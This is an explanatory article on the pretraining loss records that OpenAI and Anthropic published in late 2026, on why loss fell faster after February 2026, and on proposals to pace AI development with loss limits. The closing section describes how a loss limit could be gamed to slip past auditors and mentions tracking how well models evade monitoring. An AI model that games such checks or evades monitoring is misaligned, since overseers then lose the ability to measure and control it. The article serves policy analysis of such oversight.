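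Loss is also a poor predictor of which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would go with which level of loss. The GPT-4 technical report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was a sensible decision, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss almost exactly, but GPT-4 did far better on the task than the earlier models.

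## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records show

In late 2024 and 2025, many people concluded that pretraining had stalled. The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That month Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He explained at a conference in December that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to train on.

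These claims relied on insiders' accounts and conflated three different problems. Loss might have stopped falling as compute grew, developers might have failed to make larger training runs work, or lower loss might no longer have made models noticeably more useful. Outsiders could not tell which was true while the companies kept their losses secret.

### How people read GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, yet its reasoning model o1, released in December, was already better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming. Many commentators took the release of GPT-4.5 as confirmation that scaling had stopped producing gains.

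According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that trained GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression and trusted loss and perplexity more than benchmarks. The model's loss was 0.876, about 3 percent below GPT-4o's 0.904, after OpenAI had reportedly scaled up pretraining tenfold. The original Chinchilla formula gives a fall of about 2 percent for a tenfold increase in compute from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the formula describes web text and the methods of 2022, but it gives no sign that loss had stopped improving with scale. GPT-4.5 disappointed because reinforcement learning had meanwhile produced larger gains in ability for less money.

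Throughout 2025, Raschka argued that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring, because reasoning models got most of the attention. He had no figures from a leading closed developer to support this until 22 November 2026.

### OpenAI's record

On that day Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Private code is better for this purpose than web pages, which are much more likely to end up in a later model's training set.

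The table gives the numerical losses that Pachocki and Kaplan have stated, some of them as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is *e* to the power of minus the loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
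| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 as the one clear exception. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. As Mowshowitz reads the graph, GPT-5.5's loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's, GPT-6.2's was far lower, and an internal model's was lower still. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

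The flat stretch contains less information than its number of points suggests. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, several of those points measure nearly the same network. In that case, they show that OpenAI kept the same base model for a long time. They don't show that it couldn't have built a better one, and GPT-4.5 suggests that it could have.

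Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. With release dates there instead, readers can't tell whether a model used more compute or used it more effectively.

### A break in February 2026

In an analysis for METR published two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record and estimated from the data when the slope changed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

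The exact ratio is uncertain because the record has only 13 models, most from before the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of their fit, so the steep line does not depend on it.

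### Why a scaling law predicts a slowdown

Even a constant rate would have been better than an ordinary scaling law predicts. Take the usual formula for loss and compute, and call the part of the loss above the irreducible level X. If compute grows by a fixed factor g each year, then after t years

$$X(t) = X_0 \, g^{-\gamma t}$$

If compute grows fivefold each year, Chinchilla's exponent implies that the gap between a model's loss and the floor shrinks by 22 percent a year. Because the percentage stays the same while the gap shrinks, the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. A model that starts 0.40 nats above the floor improves by 0.088 nats in the first year, 0.069 in the second, 0.054 in the third and 0.042 in the fourth.

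Differentiating the formula gives the speed of the fall at any moment:

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \gamma \, r \, X \qquad r = \ln g$$

Here r is the yearly growth in log compute. If γ and the floor stay the same, loss can fall 7.1 times as fast only if r times X becomes 7.1 times as large. X cannot have grown, because loss was lower after the break than before it, so r must have risen at least 7.1-fold. If the formula uses effective compute, better methods also contribute to r.

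A 7.1-fold rise in the logarithmic growth rate raises the yearly growth factor to the power of 7.1. If effective compute had doubled every year before the break, it would have had to grow 137-fold a year afterwards.

Whether this is absurd depends on how fast effective compute was growing before, which we can't work out from the record without an estimate of the floor. Chinchilla's floor is too high to use here. It makes up 93 percent of the predicted loss at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same share of a loss of 0.904 would be 0.84, and OpenAI's models have since gone well below that. The table therefore shows results for several floors, using Chinchilla's exponent and a loss of 0.90 at the break. The last row instead assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by 0.028, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

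| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Floor of 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 12-fold |
| Floor of 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 29-fold |
| 0.028 per tenfold increase | 6-fold | 370,000-fold |

In the first three rows, the pace since February is close to the ninefold annual growth expected from combining the industry's spending on compute with improvements in methods. The period before February is odd because OpenAI's base models gained much less than one would expect from the compute available to leading developers. These rows also imply that GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently. With a floor of 0.5, a tenfold increase in compute should have lowered its loss by about 0.12, but the actual difference was a quarter of that.

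In the last row, the earlier years look normal, but the later growth would require a 370,000-fold increase in effective compute in one year along an unchanged curve, which no company could have achieved. If GPT-4.5 shows what the old methods could do with ten times the compute, the models of 2026 must follow a different curve, with a lower floor or a larger exponent, and adding chips to the GPT-4.5 recipe would not have produced them.

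### A backlog of research and compute

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI released several years of progress at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. Once the larger runs worked, OpenAI could apply all the research together and then scale up in several quick steps.

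Part of the evidence is a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described the model Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the date of the break. gw also guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. That model would have come five or six months after Spud, which is enough time for another large run, since outsiders estimate that such runs take three to four months.

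The identity of that model is a guess, and an executive's description of a new product is weak evidence about its causes. But the backlog explains both the long flat stretch and the drop in the record without assuming a new discovery about scaling, and it is consistent with the first three rows of the table.

If this is right, the steep fall is temporary. A few more models may benefit as OpenAI uses up its spare compute, and then loss should fall more slowly. One rough guess for the later pace is the average over the whole record, from November 2022 to November 2026, which is 0.047 a year based on METR's two rates.

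### Help from AI

AI may also be speeding up the research. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's index of ability. METR thought that AI probably drove much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. Drawing on the same investigation, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic defines that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause.

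This evidence concerns ability at Anthropic, and reinforcement learning could account for some of it, as nostalgebraist argues. Even if AI had sped up OpenAI's pretraining by the same factor of 1.9, a further factor of 3.7 would remain unexplained.

The timing also makes AI help a better explanation for the later models than for the start of the break. A model released in February or March 2026 after three or four months of pretraining must have started training by late 2025, using methods that researchers had chosen earlier. Pachocki expects the largest effect to come in the future. He thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

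If AI help is the main cause of the falling losses, they should keep falling at the present rate or faster, because each model would help build a better one. Other companies with strong research agents should also see their losses fall faster, whatever their history of failed runs.

### Better data or a better architecture

A change in the training text could lower this loss a good deal. The test consists entirely of code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. A developer who doubled that share would probably lower the loss on code more than the loss on ordinary prose. Comparing losses on several kinds of text would show whether this had happened, but OpenAI has published only one series.

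A new architecture or training method could also have lowered the curve or made it steeper. Such a gain is hard to measure because its size can depend on the scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how he thinks companies measure it. Suppose a company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The efficiency gain is then about 3.3-fold. But if the company trained the new design with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5-fold. The rest of the gain appears only because the new methods work better at larger scale.

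Methods of this kind would fit well with a backlog, because they would show little benefit in small experiments during the years when large runs were failing, then a large benefit as soon as OpenAI could scale up again.

If the next models use better data or a more efficient architecture but the scaling exponent stays the same, loss should drop once and then fall at roughly its former rate. A larger exponent would keep loss falling steeply for longer, although yearly gains would still shrink as the models approached the loss floor.

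### Whether the break is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible.

GPT-4o's new vocabulary complicates the comparison, and OpenAI may not have corrected for it. A larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more of the total loss. For example, a file might have 1,000 tokens under the old vocabulary and a loss of 0.91 nats per token, or 910 nats in total. A better model with a larger vocabulary might need 950 tokens and 860 nats. The total loss has fallen by 5.5 percent, but the loss per token has fallen only to 0.905. This could understate the improvement in the years after GPT-4. It cannot explain a drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the vocabulary again, this time towards shorter tokens.

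OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes each loss value less certain. But it tested all the models on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift their losses in the same direction. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a steady fall over several models. Still, a small sample of one company's code may be a poor guide to code in general, let alone to other text.

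Contamination would be more serious. Programmers copy code between files, so a later training set might contain passages that closely resemble the test. If a model had been trained on a tenth of the test text and its loss on that part fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its average loss would drop by 0.08, two thirds of the fall since February. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

If the break in the loss is an artefact, it should vanish on other text, and abilities should show no matching jump. So far, the indexes fit the second prediction, since neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's Capability Index breaks at the same point as the loss, according to Techkoll. The mathematical results suggest that abilities did jump, because Pachocki dates the start of the breakthroughs to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

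In a note of 5 December, METR suggests how the fall in loss could be real without a break in the indexes. Models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use output tokens, for instance in long reasoning. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the measured loss, but both indexes let models write at whatever length is useful. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly through better use of output tokens, and the models of 2026 more through better prediction, so that overall ability rose steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. This possibility also makes the indexes a less decisive test of whether the fall in loss is an artefact.

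The next few models should help separate these explanations. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, would take about five months at the rate since February, a year and a half at the average rate for the whole record, and more than three years at the rate before the break. Reaching 0.69 early would count against the idea of a backlog that is already used up, but only a new test set can rule out contamination.

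### Anthropic's record

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response. It runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models and, like OpenAI's graph, shows loss falling over time. According to Faisal, the lowest point is the most capable system Anthropic uses internally.

The two companies' loss values cannot be compared because each company used its own test text and units. The choice of unit can make a threefold difference, about as large as the gap between the values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. If OpenAI's tokens averaged 4.3 characters, as tokens did in the web text of 2020, GPT-4o's 0.904 nats per token would be 0.30 bits per character. The test text also matters, because repetitive code is much easier to predict than a novel. For the same reasons, a fall of 0.02 in one series may not be as large an improvement as the same fall in the other.

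The shapes of the curves are more informative. In an update to its November analysis, METR writes that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This supports the backlog explanation for OpenAI, since a company without failed scale-ups should have no long flat stretch to make up for. It also weakens the idea that pretraining had stalled across the industry in 2024 and 2025. Because Anthropic also saw a slight acceleration, AI help or better methods may have contributed at both companies. A fault in OpenAI's test set could not have caused Anthropic's acceleration.

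Anthropic's progress apparently needed less compute than outsiders had assumed. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about five times that much. Nesov had forecast that a leading company's pretraining in 2026 would take 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 13 times as much as these models used. Much of the recorded improvement must therefore have come from better methods and data, not just larger runs.

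Neither company's record isolates the effect of sparse attention. Neither company has said which of its models use it, if any do, and each point on the curves combines changes in size, text, architecture and training. An average loss on code would also be a poor way to detect the effect, because most tokens depend on nearby text. To show how much sparse attention contributed, a company would have to publish losses for pairs of models that differ only in their attention, over a range of compute and context lengths.

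### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the record to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Limiting loss has an advantage over limiting training compute because it also covers efficiency gains, which let a company reach the same loss with fewer operations.

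Kaplan is willing to share losses but objects to using them as the only limit. The losses don't measure what training adds after pretraining. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

A company could also easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker, for example by changing how it trains. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version would be enough to get around a limit. If half a percent of the test tokens contained the letter and the model gave each of them a probability of one in a million, they would add about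 0.07 to the loss, which is the difference between 0.76 and 0.69. Auditors would probably notice this trick, but an unusual vocabulary or a training objective other than predicting the next token would be harder to judge.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Citing Anthropic's post, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the delay to find better training methods.

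Larsen and colleagues consider those unused methods a serious problem. If research continues while a limit is in force, a company that later breaks the limit could catch up with the old trend very quickly, and others could steal the methods in the meantime. They also think current base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, because a delay has value even if companies later recover some of the lost progress, and because an imperfect standard can be improved. They would prefer a standard that also restricts research on pretraining methods.

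Pachocki had already named several of the difficulties: comparing losses between companies, linking them to concrete dangers, covering progress outside pretraining, and not knowing the floor. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make losses comparable with a shared test set. Choosing a limit is hard without knowing the floor, because a limit of 0.70 would leave little room for improvement if the floor were 0.65 but a great deal if it were 0.3.

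Kaplan proposes tracking three things instead of setting a single limit on loss: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about self-improving AI.
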